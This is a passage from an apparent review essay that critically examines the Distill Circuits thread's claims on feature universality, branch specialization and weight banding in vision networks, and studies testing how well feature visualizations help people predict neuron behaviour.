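The thread's third claim, universality, holds that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that good evidence for it would come from carefully characterizing several features and showing that those same features, not merely correlated ones, form in many models. Researchers would then trace the features over several layers and show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each model.

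They had not done this. They reported that curve detectors occurred in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully, and that some low-level features also formed repeatedly in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch. But they called all this evidence anecdotal and left open whether such features were "the exception or the rule".

Ten months later, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* concluded that this family, at least, seemed to be the rule. The authors had found similar neurons in three other networks:

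| Network | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | about 33% |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | about 29% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | about 33% |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | about 29% |

Depth is the layer's position divided by the total number of layers. The matches are harder to dismiss because they are individual neurons, not combinations of neurons chosen to imitate the ones in InceptionV1. Each network had its own family of detectors whose orientations covered the full circle, though the exact orientations varied.

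The detectors appear at strikingly similar depths across the networks, but the percentages are less precise than they look. AlexNet has only eight layers with weights, so moving its detectors by one layer would change their depth by more than ten percentage points. It is about as informative to say that the detectors appear early in the networks, but not in the first layer.

The article partly takes the second step that Olah and colleagues had asked for. It factorizes the weights of the high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, a version of InceptionV3 and a version of ResNetV2-50, and again finds a fine-texture factor and a smooth-texture factor with nearly symmetric weights. This is better evidence than a similar-looking neuron, because two networks could detect the same thing in quite different ways. However, the factorization covers only one step of the circuit, and for the other networks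 the article relies on feature visualizations and weights without repeating the tuning curves.

All these networks are convolutional, and most were trained on ImageNet, so the similarity might come from the photographs or from the architecture. A version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places provides a partial check. In it, the researchers found what they called candidate detectors for three directions. They expected the family to appear with most practical datasets, though they could imagine an artificial one for which it wouldn't. Building such a dataset would have shown what the family depends on, but nobody in the thread tried.

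### Searching for matches automatically

Comparing neurons by eye is slow, and a person who expects to find a match may see one that isn't there. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) describes an automatic search for matching neurons across eight vision models. These models differ much more than the networks in the Distill article. Some classify images, some learned without labels or from captions, and three generate pictures. Two are vision transformers rather than convolutional networks.

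The method feeds the same images to two models and compares the activation maps of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other, whatever their layers. It resizes the maps to match, then calculates their correlation across all positions in all images. Two neurons count as a match only if each is among the five neurons most correlated with the other.

To compare several models, the researchers generated 1,600 images with one of the image-generating models and looked for neurons in it that had a match in every other model. They then grouped neurons that seemed to duplicate one another. This typically left about 50 shared concepts, including parts of objects, such as noses and ears, and properties such as contours, shading and the colour red.

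These results extend universality well beyond one architecture and one task. But as in the earlier correlation studies, matched neurons might detect different things that occur together, such as fur and dogs' bodies. Comparing the maps position by position only partly solves this problem, because things that occur together are usually in the same places.

*Rosetta Neurons* includes a further check that can sometimes separate such cases. The researchers adjusted the input to the picture generator until its neuron reproduced the activation map of the matched neuron in another model. They did this from several random starting inputs, which produced varied pictures. For one pair of neurons, these pictures showed that the shared concept was "red", although the photographs alone could have suggested "hat". They also used the matches to transfer a dog's pose to a generated cat, which would be difficult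 if the neurons corresponded only by accident.

Fifty concepts is a small number for models with thousands of neurons each, but the models may share more than the search could find. A concept counted only if every model compared had a neuron for it and it appeared in the generated images. The search also compared single neurons, so it would have missed a feature that one network represents with a single neuron and another with several. Finding such features would require comparing directions in activation space, for instance with one sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of several networks.

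*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) looks for Rosetta neurons in models of different sizes, including language models. It gives examples of neurons matched across three families of language models, at sizes from around 400 million parameters to 12 to 14 billion. For vision, it matches neurons in image generators with neurons in OpenCLIP, a family of models trained on images and captions. A language model wrote the descriptions of what the matched text neurons respond to. The examples show that such matches exist in both small and large models, but not how common they are.

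### Frequency boundaries in the mouse brain

Olah and colleagues were especially excited by the possibility that artificial networks could predict a feature that biologists didn't know about and then found in an animal. This would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Biologists already knew about curve detectors, but some neuroscientists had suggested to the group that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

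The closest thing to confirmation so far comes from mice. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, studied neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input. On the first day, they showed 5,100 ImageNet photographs to awake mice and recorded the activity of thousands of neurons through a microscope. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. Across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the median noise-adjusted correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71.

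The researchers then used a kind of feature visualization on the model of each neuron to find the image that excited it most, along with 20 others that were as different from one another as possible while still producing at least 85% of the maximum predicted response. The next day, they showed these images to the same neurons in the same mice to check that the results were not limited to the model. In a test of 500 neurons, the 20 varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image.

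For many neurons, the varied images had two regions. One contained the same pattern in every image, while the other contained what looked like different pieces of a single texture. Ding and colleagues tested this description by building new images from a fixed part and random pieces of a texture. In the mice, these images produced 86% of the response to the original varied images. When the texture filled both regions, the response fell to 31%.

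In about three quarters of the neurons analysed, the changing region preferred a higher spatial frequency than the fixed region, while only around 5% showed the opposite preference. Ding and colleagues then took outlines of birds from photographs and filled the bird and the background with stripes. For 99% of the neurons, the image that excited them most contained a boundary, and for most of those neurons the stripes on its two sides differed in frequency. Simulated classical V1 cells, which respond to stripes or edges at one angle, mostly preferred stripes with no boundary.

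Ding and colleagues saw a close parallel with the high-low frequency detectors of artificial networks, and suggested that both might help find object boundaries. Mice don't learn to see from photographs, so if the parallel holds, blurred camera backgrounds can't be the only reason these detectors form. The researchers also cited studies in which people often see the higher-frequency region as the object.

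The match is not exact. A high-low frequency detector responds to smooth texture in general, whereas the fixed region of a mouse neuron prefers a particular pattern. When the researchers replaced that pattern with random pieces of photographs, the response dropped to 55%. The other region was less selective, and a texture designed for a different neuron still produced 74% of the response.

The fifteen detectors make up about 6% of mixed3a and look like a separate family. In the mouse, by contrast, most of the neurons analysed had the frequency bias to some degree, and their measured tolerance of changes to the image varied continuously.

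The evidence on frequency is also less direct than the evidence for the two regions. Ding and colleagues ran the tests with birds and stripes only on the model. With pieces of natural photographs, frequency correlated weakly with the predicted response (median correlation 0.09 in the changing region and −0.14 in the fixed one). A closer comparison would be to show the rotated drawings from the Distill article to both the mice and InceptionV1, and check whether the mouse neurons respond over a similarly narrow range of orientations.

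The researchers searched for whatever changes a neuron would tolerate rather than setting out to test the Distill prediction, so they are less likely to have found two frequencies because they wanted to. But the groups were not entirely separate, since Sophia Sanborn, one of the study's 31 authors, is also among the people Olah and colleagues thanked for discussing links between their work and neuroscience.

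In the abstract of a preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), Ding, Tran and colleagues suggested that "universal visual representations" govern both biological and artificial systems. They left this out of the published abstract, and in the discussion they say only that the feature may be common to both. They also want to know whether the findings extend to other species, such as monkeys, whose V1 differs from that of mice in important ways.

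Universality is a claim about circuits as well as features, but mice have provided less evidence about circuits. Ding and colleagues used MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from mouse neurons with a map of their connections. They examined 706 connected pairs and found that the receiving neuron usually tolerated more variation in the image than the sending one. The difference was slightly larger than for nearby pairs with no connection. This fits the general idea that the brain builds tolerant detectors from more specific ones. It doesn't show whether a mouse neuron gets its two regions from separate detectors of fine and smooth texture, as the neurons in InceptionV1 do. The 706 pairs involved only 19 sending neurons, and answering that question would require tracing several inputs to the same receiving neuron.

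## Why do similar neurons gather in the same branch?

Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors are small families of neurons with circuits that a person can trace. *Branch Specialization* looks for structure on a larger scale, and reports that when a layer consists of parallel branches, neurons that detect related things tend to end up in the same branch. In an ordinary layer, by contrast, the order of the neurons is arbitrary, so a curve detector is as likely to be first as last.

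The earliest example known to the Distill group comes from AlexNet. Its designers split the first two layers into two branches to train the network on two graphics processors. They noticed that black-and-white Gabor filters had formed in one branch and colour detectors with low spatial frequency in the other, though nothing in the training procedure required this division.

The same split appears when researchers retrain AlexNet, when they divide the early layers of other architectures in two, and when they train on photographs of places. The Distill group used feature visualization and found that the split extends to AlexNet's second layer. In the later layers they saw only dozens of small clusters of neurons, and they couldn't be confident that these were more than patterns in noise.

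The group also reports specialization in residual networks, which have no obvious branches. Each block adds its output to a running total, so two blocks can work partly in parallel. The group saw specialization mostly in very deep residual networks such as ResNet-152, but gave no counts.

### How a small lead can grow

The proposed explanation is a feedback loop during training. Suppose the first half of a branch happens to start with slightly more colour detectors than the other branches. Neurons in the second half can then reduce the network's errors most easily by detecting something that depends on colour. Once they do, better colour detectors in the first half reduce errors more than before, so training tends to improve them, which makes colour even more useful to the second half.

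InceptionV1's bottlenecks strongly favour grouping similar neurons in the same branch. In mixed3a, the 5×5 branch compresses 192 incoming channels into 16 (Szegedy, Liu et al., *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, 2014), and all 32 of its neurons have to work from those 16. Neurons that need the same information can easily share these channels, while a colour detector and a curve detector would compete for them.

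A simplified calculation shows how an early lead can grow. Two paths each multiply the input by two weights in a row, and the network is trained to make the sum of the results equal the input. Path A starts with both weights at 0.2 and path B with both at 0.1, so they contribute 0.04 and 0.01 times the input. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other weight on its path. Because the two weights on each path start equal, all four grow by the same percentage at each step. Training stops when the contributions reach about 0.8 and 0.2, so path A's lead grows from 0.03 to about 0.6.

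*A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) describes paths in linear networks of this kind as competing to account for the data. A path specializes if it finishes learning before the other begins, and the balance of the starting weights affects whether that happens. This makes the feedback loop plausible, but the Distill group called the loop an intuition and didn't test it by watching a branch form.

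### Nine out of nine, thirty out of thirty

The clearest evidence comes from the 5×5 branches of two adjacent layers in InceptionV1. All nine of mixed3a's black-and-white versus colour detectors are in its 5×5 branch, which has 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. In mixed3b, the 5×5 branch has 96 of 480 neurons and contains all 30 curve-related features, including curves, double curves, circles, spirals and S-shapes.

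To find the probability of getting the first result by chance, we can treat the nine detectors as placed at random. The first has a 32/256 probability of landing in the branch. If it does, 31 of the remaining 255 places are in the branch, so the second has a probability of 31/255, and so on down to 24/248 for the ninth. The answer is the product of the nine fractions. For the curve features, the product has 30 fractions, from 96/480 to 67/451.

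| | mixed3a | mixed3b |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the layer in the 5×5 branch | 12.5% | 20% |
| Family members in the branch | 9 of 9 | 30 of 30 |
| Average number expected by chance | about 1 | 6 |
| Probability that all land there by chance | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.7 × 10⁻²³ |
| Bound given in *Branch Specialization* | less than 10⁻⁸ | less than 10⁻²⁰ |

Both bounds are correct and conservative. The first probability is a quarter of its bound, and the second is almost 600 times smaller than its bound.

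The calculation assumes that someone fixed the categories without knowing which branch each neuron was in. But the group discovered branch specialization because an early version of Microscope made it easy to browse the neurons in a layer. The neurons of one branch have consecutive numbers, so anyone browsing in order sees them together. A person who has just looked at twenty curve detectors may be more likely to call the next neuron curve-related. "Curve-related" is also a broad category that combines several smaller families, and someone could unintentionally define it to fit whatever the branch contained.

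These problems probably didn't create the effect. Even if the researchers had tried a thousand combinations of family and branch and reported only the best, the chance of finding at least one as extreme as the mixed3a result would be under three in a million. If they had overlooked ten curve-related neurons in other branches of mixed3b, the chance of finding at least 30 of 40 in the 5×5 branch would still be less than one in a trillion.

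The calculation also treats the 30 features as independent, though many of them share inputs and probably formed together. If they behaved like three independent groups, the probability that all three landed in the branch would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. The tiny figures therefore rule out random scattering, but they don't measure how strongly branching causes similar neurons to group together. In a fairer test, someone would sort the neurons after they had been shuffled and their numbers removed, and only then count how many came from each branch.

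### The branch or the size of its filters

The specialized branches also have the largest filters in their layers. A larger filter covers more of the image, so it might simply be better for detecting curves. Szegedy and colleagues, who designed InceptionV1, had expected some division of this kind. They argued that some groups of correlated neurons would be more spread out over the image than others, and included larger filters to cover them.

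The Distill group acknowledged this confound and responded by comparing mixed3a and mixed3b, adjacent layers that work at the same scale and contain fairly similar features. If filter size alone decided where features formed, the 5×5 branch of mixed3a should have curves and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b should have colour detectors, but neither branch has the expected features.

That is a good argument against filter size as the only cause. But filter size and branching could still work together, with the larger filters making curves likely to form in the 5×5 branch in mixed3b and the feedback loop then gathering the rest of the family there. The two branches also differ in other ways, since the one in mixed3b has three times as many neurons and a bottleneck twice as wide. AlexNet is arguably better evidence against filter size as the only cause, because its two branches have filters of the same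 size and still separate colour from black and white.

The group also described the 5×5 branch as the smallest, and suggested that specialization is easiest to see when a branch is a small fraction of its layer. But the pooling branch is the same size in mixed3a, where each has 32 neurons, and smaller in mixed3b, where it has 64 neurons and the 5×5 branch has 96. *Branch Specialization* gives no counts for the pooling branches. Those counts would have helped to separate the effects of size and filter, because the pooling branches have few neurons but no 5×5 convolution.

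### Looking for the split in layers without branches

Since the same division recurs in different networks, "Branch Specialization" raises the possibility that branches only expose a structure that exists anyway. A network without branches might contain two groups of neurons, with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between them. If a designer added branches, each group would end up in its own branch.

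"Branch Specialization" tested this on the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. It took the absolute values of the weights, so that strong inhibiting connections counted as much as strong exciting ones, and then applied singular value decomposition (SVD). Like NMF, SVD splits a table into parts, each the product of a row pattern and a column pattern, but it orders them from largest to smallest.

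Here is an invented table of absolute weights, with first-layer neurons as rows and second-layer neurons as columns:

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabor 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Colour 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The largest part covers the block of fours. Its row pattern (0, 0, 1, 1) separates the colour detectors from the Gabor filters, and its column pattern identifies R and S as the neurons that use colour. The second part covers the block of twos.

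In the real network, the first pattern separated colour from black and white, and the second seemed to separate high from low frequency. Both names have question marks after them in the paper's plot. The same two patterns appeared in a version of InceptionV1 trained on Places365.

One weakness of this test is that, in a table without negative numbers, the largest part also reflects which neurons have large weights overall. If every Gabor row in the example were 1, 1, 1, 1 and every colour row 2, 2, 2, 2, the first pattern would still separate the two kinds, although both would connect to the same neurons in the same proportions. *Branch Specialization* doesn't mention a correction for this. Its plots of the second-layer neurons help, since those neurons should also fall into two groups if the split is real, but the article doesn't compare the plots with ones made from shuffled weights.

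The second pattern led to a prediction. If frequency is the next largest division, a first layer with more than two branches should specialize by frequency as well as colour. The group trained a small ImageNet model with four branches in the first layer and an architecture roughly like InceptionV1's in the rest. The four branches contained:

- high-frequency black-and-white filters
- medium-frequency filters, mostly black-and-white
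- medium-frequency colour filters
- low-frequency colour filters.

The prediction could have failed, but it came true. However, the test covered only one model, the results were judged by eye, and colour and frequency didn't vary independently. The branches run in a single order from fine black-and-white to coarse colour, so a single underlying property could have produced all four.

### Identical branches

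Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, built networks whose branches differed only in their random starting weights, which removes the confound with filter size. Each branch processed the whole input separately, and the network added their outputs.

Their image classifier had 16 branches, each a slimmed-down residual network with about 80,000 parameters. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After training, some branches contributed mainly to certain classes, while others produced almost nothing for any image. Branches also specialized within classes. Among photographs of horses, deer and birds, one branch was most confident about close-ups of heads and another about whole bodies. In a network that generated pictures of animals, nine branches specialized in different features, such as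 fur texture, whiskers and colour.

Brokman and Gilboa explained this by splitting the gradient for each weight into two factors. The first is shared by all branches and depends on the error of the combined output. The second measures how much the weight affects its own branch. Suppose the correct output is 1, and two branches contribute 0.9 and 0.1. The total is correct, so the shared factor is zero and neither branch changes, even though the second contributes little. A branch that learns faster can therefore leave the others with little or no error to learn from.

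They also conjectured that, by the end of training, the second factor is close to zero for most weights and images. A small change to one branch would then leave the gradients of the other branches unchanged, so each branch could settle independently. Their measurements on the first layers of the 16 branches roughly fitted this conjecture. They described the mathematics as preliminary.

This shows that branches can specialize even when they have the same design. It doesn't explain why curves and circles gather in the same branch, because these branches were almost complete networks that divided up images or parts of the output. The branches of an Inception block are only two layers deep, and the next block can use everything they produce. The Distill article also describes nothing like the silent branches.

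*What Matters in Branch Specialization?*, a 2021 workshop submission on the website of the Kreiman laboratory, tested networks with two branches, either different or identical, on simpler tasks using small images of Gabor patterns. The first networks had one convolutional branch and one fully connected branch, in which every neuron received input from the whole image or the whole previous layer. The networks had to estimate the angle of the stripes and the average colour. In all ten training runs, the convolutional branch estimated the angle and the fully connected branch estimated the colour, as the researchers had expected from the branches' designs.

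They measured this by setting one branch's output to zero and recording the average squared error. In the other experiments, both branches were convolutional and the tasks were to estimate angle and size, either together or in alternation. The table gives the errors for angle:

| Working branches | Different branches, both tasks together | Identical branches, both tasks together | Identical, tasks alternate every epoch | Identical, tasks alternate every 10 epochs |
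|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.0074 | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0835 |
| Only the one better at angle | 0.0074 | 0.0498 | 0.0065 | 0.1247 |
| Only the one worse at angle | 0.3367 | 0.2724 | 0.3392 | 0.2453 |
| Neither | 0.3367 | 0.3381 | 0.3392 | 0.3397 |

An epoch is one pass through the training images. In the first and third experiments, only one branch estimated the angle. The result of the second is less clear. The researchers named the branches by their performance on size, and the reported errors imply that the branch better at size was also better at angle. If the names are right, one branch did most of both tasks, although the paper describes the tasks as going to different branches.

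With ten epochs between switches, the two branches shared the work more evenly. The researchers concluded that the training schedule can control specialization. But the intact network's error was about 13 times as high as with a switch every epoch, so the branches may have shared the task because neither had learned it well.

Separation doesn't always lead to specialization. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) found that a network can be divided into modules to a moderately high degree and still have almost no division of function. Very sparse connections between modules were necessary to ensure specialization. The branches of an Inception block are at least that sparsely connected while they run. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) also warns that separate modules need not acquire meaningful roles.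 Its method instead makes groups of neurons compete for inputs during training.

### Branches in the later layers

The Distill group thought that the 5×5 branch of mixed4a specialized in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry, but they had no full taxonomy of the layer, so they could not check this by counting. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) studied this layer and the four after it. He trained a sparse autoencoder on each whole layer, allowing 32 features to be active at once, and measured how much of a feature's direction lay in a given branch.

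His examples from the 5×5 branch of mixed4a fit the earlier guess about shapes. In mixed4b and mixed4c, the same branch had many features for animals in a particular position or facing a particular way, and in mixed4d and mixed4e it had features for particular species. Colour features in mixed4d were concentrated in the 1×1 branch. He also traced a circuit from detectors of left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b, through an animal detector in mixed4c, to features for dogs' fur and legs in mixed4d.

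Bozoukov described the feature in mixed4c as specialized because about 40% of its norm, or length, came from the 5×5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 512 neurons, or 12.5%. If the 40% is a ratio of squared lengths, it shows a clear concentration, because a feature spread evenly over the layer would score 12.5%. If it is a ratio of lengths, an evenly spread feature would score √0.125, or 35%. He doesn't say which ratio he used or give a baseline. The animal-part features in mixed4d mostly scored between 40% and 60%, which is above both baselines but not far above the second. He also presented selected examples and no taxonomy, so odds like those for the curve features can't be calculated.

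The curve result has better support. For an appendix to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained a sparse autoencoder on all of mixed3b. The features most concentrated in the 5×5 branch tended to be curve detectors. The highest share of any feature in that branch was about 80%, well above either baseline for the branch (20% or 45%). But no feature lay entirely in the branch, and many seemed to be spread over several. Each neuron belongs to only one branch, so the Distill group's neuron counts make the division look cleaner than it is.

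Bozoukov suggested that the feedback loop might extend from one layer to the next, since similar features seemed to form in branches with the same filter size. But the 5×5 branch of mixed4c receives the output of all four branches of mixed4b, so a loop inside one branch doesn't obviously explain why animal features also gather in the 5×5 branch of the next block. The shared filter size might explain it. To separate the two causes, someone could train InceptionV1 several times with the same filter size in every branch and check whether the animal features still gather, and whether they form in the same branch each time.

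## Why do the weights of the last layer form horizontal bands?

Ludwig Schubert, one of the Distill researchers, discovered weight banding by accident and took it for a bug. Pictures of the weights in InceptionV1's last convolutional layer showed horizontal stripes for neuron after neuron. No individual weight was unusual, but the neurons were strikingly alike. *Weight Banding* compares the layer to a slide of muscle tissue, which stands out from other tissue because of its regular stripes.

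Like branch specialization, banding is a pattern across a whole layer. The researchers could see it because they used NMF to show each neuron's weights as one small coloured picture. According to *Visualizing Weights*, anyone who visualizes a network this way will quickly find bands in its last few layers if it ends in global average pooling.

In a horizontal band, a neuron has similar weights along one row of its filter. The neuron's response hardly changes when an input feature moves left or right, but it does change when the feature moves up or down. The Distill group hypothesized that networks learn these bands to preserve spatial information that pooling would otherwise destroy. Michael Petrov investigated when the bands form by modifying networks and retraining them.

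### How averaging loses position

Older image classifiers such as AlexNet have a fully connected layer after the last convolution, with a separate weight for each channel at each position. *LogAvgExp Provides a Principled and Performant Global Pooling Operator* (2021) points out that this layer contains most of the network's parameters. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed global average pooling instead, which replaces each channel's grid of activations with their average. This step has no parameters to overfit, and its result is less sensitive to an object's position in the image. But it also loses information. *Wise-SrNet* (2021) notes that it reduces 49 values per channel to one on a 7×7 grid.

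Suppose a layer detects sky and grass on a grid with five rows, and each feature's activation is the same across a row. A neuron with banded weights in the next layer adds the sky activation from one row above to the grass activation from one row below, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU.

| | Sky above grass | Grass above sky |
|---|---|---|
| Sky activations, top row to bottom | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
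| Average for sky | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Grass activations, top row to bottom | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Average for grass | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Banded neuron, top row to bottom | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Average for the banded neuron | 0.2 | 0 |

The averages for sky and grass are the same in both images, so we can't use them to tell which image is upside down. We can use the banded neuron's average, because the neuron compares the rows before the averaging. The ReLU is also necessary. Without it, the neuron's five values would add up to −3 in both images, so its averages would be equal too.

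The banded neuron records whether sky is above grass, which is a relative position. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* that absolute position, such as whether an object is in the top left corner, can also survive the averaging. They placed small photographs on a black grid and trained a network ending in global average pooling to report the location. The network was right every time, even with 49 possible locations. A channel can learn to fire only for objects in one part of the image, and its average then reveals where the object is. When they shuffled the order of the averages before the final layer, accuracy on the 49 locations dropped to about 21%.

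This makes it plausible that a network can learn to preserve information about position through a pooling step. However, Islam and colleagues explicitly excluded relative position from their study and didn't look for bands.

### Changing the images or the pooling

Petrov used a simplified network for most of his experiments, with six groups of convolutions separated by pooling layers that shrink the grid. Global average pooling then reduces the output to 512 values, one per channel, and a fully connected layer turns these into scores for 1,001 categories. He trained the network on ImageNet for 90 epochs. Bands reliably formed in its last convolutional layer, 5b, and usually formed in the two layers before it.

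The first test was to rotate all the training images by 90 degrees. The bands became vertical, whereas a numerical fault or code that treated rows and columns differently should have left them horizontal. The direction of the bands therefore depends on the photographs, presumably because most photographs have a consistent top and bottom, with sky above grass for example, while a dog may face left or right.

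Petrov then removed the global average pooling, so that the fully connected layer received all 49 positions of the 7×7 grid separately. The bands disappeared. The change also multiplied the number of weights in that layer by 49, from about 0.5 million to 25 million, and the network overfitted its training images.

In a third experiment, he averaged only along each row. This preserves vertical but not horizontal position, and needs only seven times as many weights as the original. *Strip Pooling* (2020) had already used averages over single rows and columns in networks that label the parts of a scene. If the hypothesis is right, a network that keeps vertical position should no longer need bands. The bands did seem to vanish from 5b, but the layer before it, 5a, had clear bands like those in the original network's 5b.

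*Weight Banding* calls this result surprising and says the bands reappear one layer earlier. But the original network usually had bands in that layer too, so they may have stayed there. Either way, the hypothesis doesn't explain why 5a would have bands when the final step preserves vertical position. Several other changes to the simplified network left the bands in place.

To check the two main results, the group trained three well-known networks from scratch, each in three versions:

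| Network | Normal training | Images rotated by 90 degrees | Final pooling removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | Horizontal bands | Vertical bands | No bands |
| ResNet50 | Horizontal bands | Vertical bands | No bands |
| VGG19 | Horizontal bands | Clear response to the rotation | Bands much like those after normal training |

The exception may be a bigger problem than the article suggests. In their standard forms, neither VGG nor AlexNet uses global average pooling. Stanford course slides (2021) show that VGG-16, a close relative of VGG19, has 2×2 max pooling after its last convolution, which leaves a 7×7 grid for the fully connected layers. AlexNet also has max pooling at that point, although *Weight Banding* says it has none.

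If the group used the standard VGG19, its bands formed without global average pooling, and removing the max pooling would have made little difference to how much positional information reached the fully connected layers. In that case, banding doesn't require global average pooling, and something else must explain why VGG19 has bands and AlexNet doesn't.

### What causes the bands and what they do

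Much of the thread describes a single trained network. This can show that the last layer has bands, but not why they formed. Comparing trained networks helps only a little. AlexNet has no bands, but it differs from InceptionV1 in its depth, its filters and much else, any of which could be the reason. By retraining a network with one deliberate change, Petrov could attribute a difference in the result to that change.

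The rotation experiment shows that the orientation of the training images determines the orientation of the bands. The result is especially clear because rotating the images changes neither the architecture nor the number of weights, and the bands changed orientation in all four networks.

The evidence that pooling contributes to the bands is good but less clear-cut. Removing pooling eliminated the bands in three of the four networks, so it helped cause them there. But in the simplified network, removing it also added about 25 million weights and led to overfitting. A network that can memorize its training images through the fully connected layer may be less likely to develop orderly filters in the layer before it.

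One could separate these effects by still reducing each channel to a single value, but using a weighted average with a learned weight for each of the channel's 49 positions. That would add only 512 × 49 = 25,088 weights to the simplified network. If the bands still disappeared, the loss of position would be a more convincing explanation than the number of weights.

None of these experiments shows what the bands do for the network. The results fit the idea that bands preserve vertical position. AlexNet's fully connected weights, which vary strongly with height in the image, also fit this idea. AlexNet apparently uses vertical position to classify photographs, so a network with global average pooling could benefit from another way to preserve it. But *Weight Banding* goes too far when it says the rotation experiment shows that the bands encode useful information, because a pattern can depend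 on the training images without improving classification.

Testing what the bands do would require altering them, and *Weight Banding* reports no such test. A researcher could replace each filter's weights with their average over the rows, which would remove the bands but keep the total input from each channel. If the bands carry information about vertical position, the network should then make more errors, particularly when it has to distinguish an image from one with the same parts in a different vertical order. Averaging over the columns instead should do much less harm.

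### Useful structure or degeneration

A layer full of similar filters could also be a sign of wasted capacity. *CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) measured how varied the filters were in each layer of 647 trained networks, using more than 1.4 billion 3×3 filters. The measure is zero if every filter is a rescaled copy of one pattern, and about 0.95 if all nine weights vary equally and independently. The average fell from 0.75 in early layers to 0.5 in deep ones, and filters in the last tenth of a network differed most from those elsewhere.

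Gavrikov and Keuper considered very low diversity a form of degeneration, often caused by a network having more capacity than its task required. Their measure can't distinguish degeneration from useful banding. If every 3×3 filter in a layer had equal weights along each row, only three numbers per filter could vary, and the diversity score could not exceed about 0.48. A layer could get the same score because most of its filters were nearly blank. They didn't test for bands, so the low scores don't show that banding is common or harmful.

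Gavrikov and Keuper later showed that networks can work without learning these filters. In *The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023), they left every filter larger than 1×1 at its random starting values and trained the rest of the network. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 and several similar networks lost only about 3 to 8 percentage points of accuracy, while ResNet-18 lost 35. ResNet-50 and the similar networks have 1×1 convolutions after the larger filters, and these can combine many random filters into a useful one.

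The Distill group found bands in ResNet50, among other networks. With random filters, ResNet50 can't form bands in its last 3×3 layer, yet it keeps most of its accuracy. The bands may matter little, or the 1×1 convolutions may build banded filters out of random ones. Displaying the combined filters of such a network with NMF would help decide between these explanations.

### No recommendation for design

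The Distill group didn't know whether banding was good or bad. If a network had a more efficient way to pass on spatial information, its channels might be free to represent relationships between features without also tracking position. But the group had no evidence that such a network would perform better, and they wrote that they had no recommendation or action to take from the finding. They were interested because a design decision had a consistent effect on the weights, which seemed like the kind of knowledge that could eventually help improve designs.

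They also wrote that one would expect people who understand neural networks to be able to design better ones, but that they weren't sure interpretability research had produced any significant success of this kind. They thought this hinted at significant limitations in their own work. The newsletter Dynamically Typed described the article's conclusions as "not the most significant", but the observation as very interesting.

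Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of weight banding or a test of what the bands do. Branch specialization has received more attention, for example in Bozoukov's study of InceptionV1's later layers. Both papers by Gavrikov and Keuper cite *Weight Banding*, but only in a list of the thread's articles. The Distill group had discussed further experiments but had not run them when *Weight Banding* came out.

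## How far can the thread's methods of checking be trusted?

The Circuits researchers relied most on feature visualization and dataset examples. They tested only a few families of neurons with drawn stimuli or hand-labelled photographs. They named most neurons from these pictures and from connections to other neurons named the same way. Olah and colleagues thought the two kinds of picture together already made quite a strong argument. From late 2020, other researchers tested how well such pictures help people predict what a neuron will do.

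### Guessing which photograph a neuron prefers

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran their tests on InceptionV1 itself. Participants saw either feature visualizations or ImageNet photographs, nine that activated a neuron very strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible. They then picked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly.

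In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with visualizations and 92% with photographs. Guessing would give 50%, and people who saw no reference images did little better. Participants were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 72% with visualizations and 91% with photographs. Experts in neural networks did no better than lay people.

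Both kinds of picture therefore contain information about a neuron, which supports the thread's practice of using them together. But the visualizations did not do better than the other kind, which suggests that isolating a feature does not make them more informative about ordinary images.

The high scores also need careful interpretation. Borowski and colleagues took the two new photographs from opposite ends of the neuron's range to get the best possible performance, so a rough idea of what activated the neuron was often enough to choose correctly. Some participants said the weakly activating images were important to their decisions. When people saw just one strongly activating image and no weak ones, they scored about 65% with a visualization and 73% with a photograph. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and couldn't explain how they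 had done it.

### Covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) investigated the harder question of whether feature visualizations help people predict the effect of changing an image. They took photographs that strongly activated a neuron in InceptionV1 and made two copies of each, one with a square patch covering the place where it reduced the activation most and the other with the patch where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to say which copy still activated the neuron more strongly.

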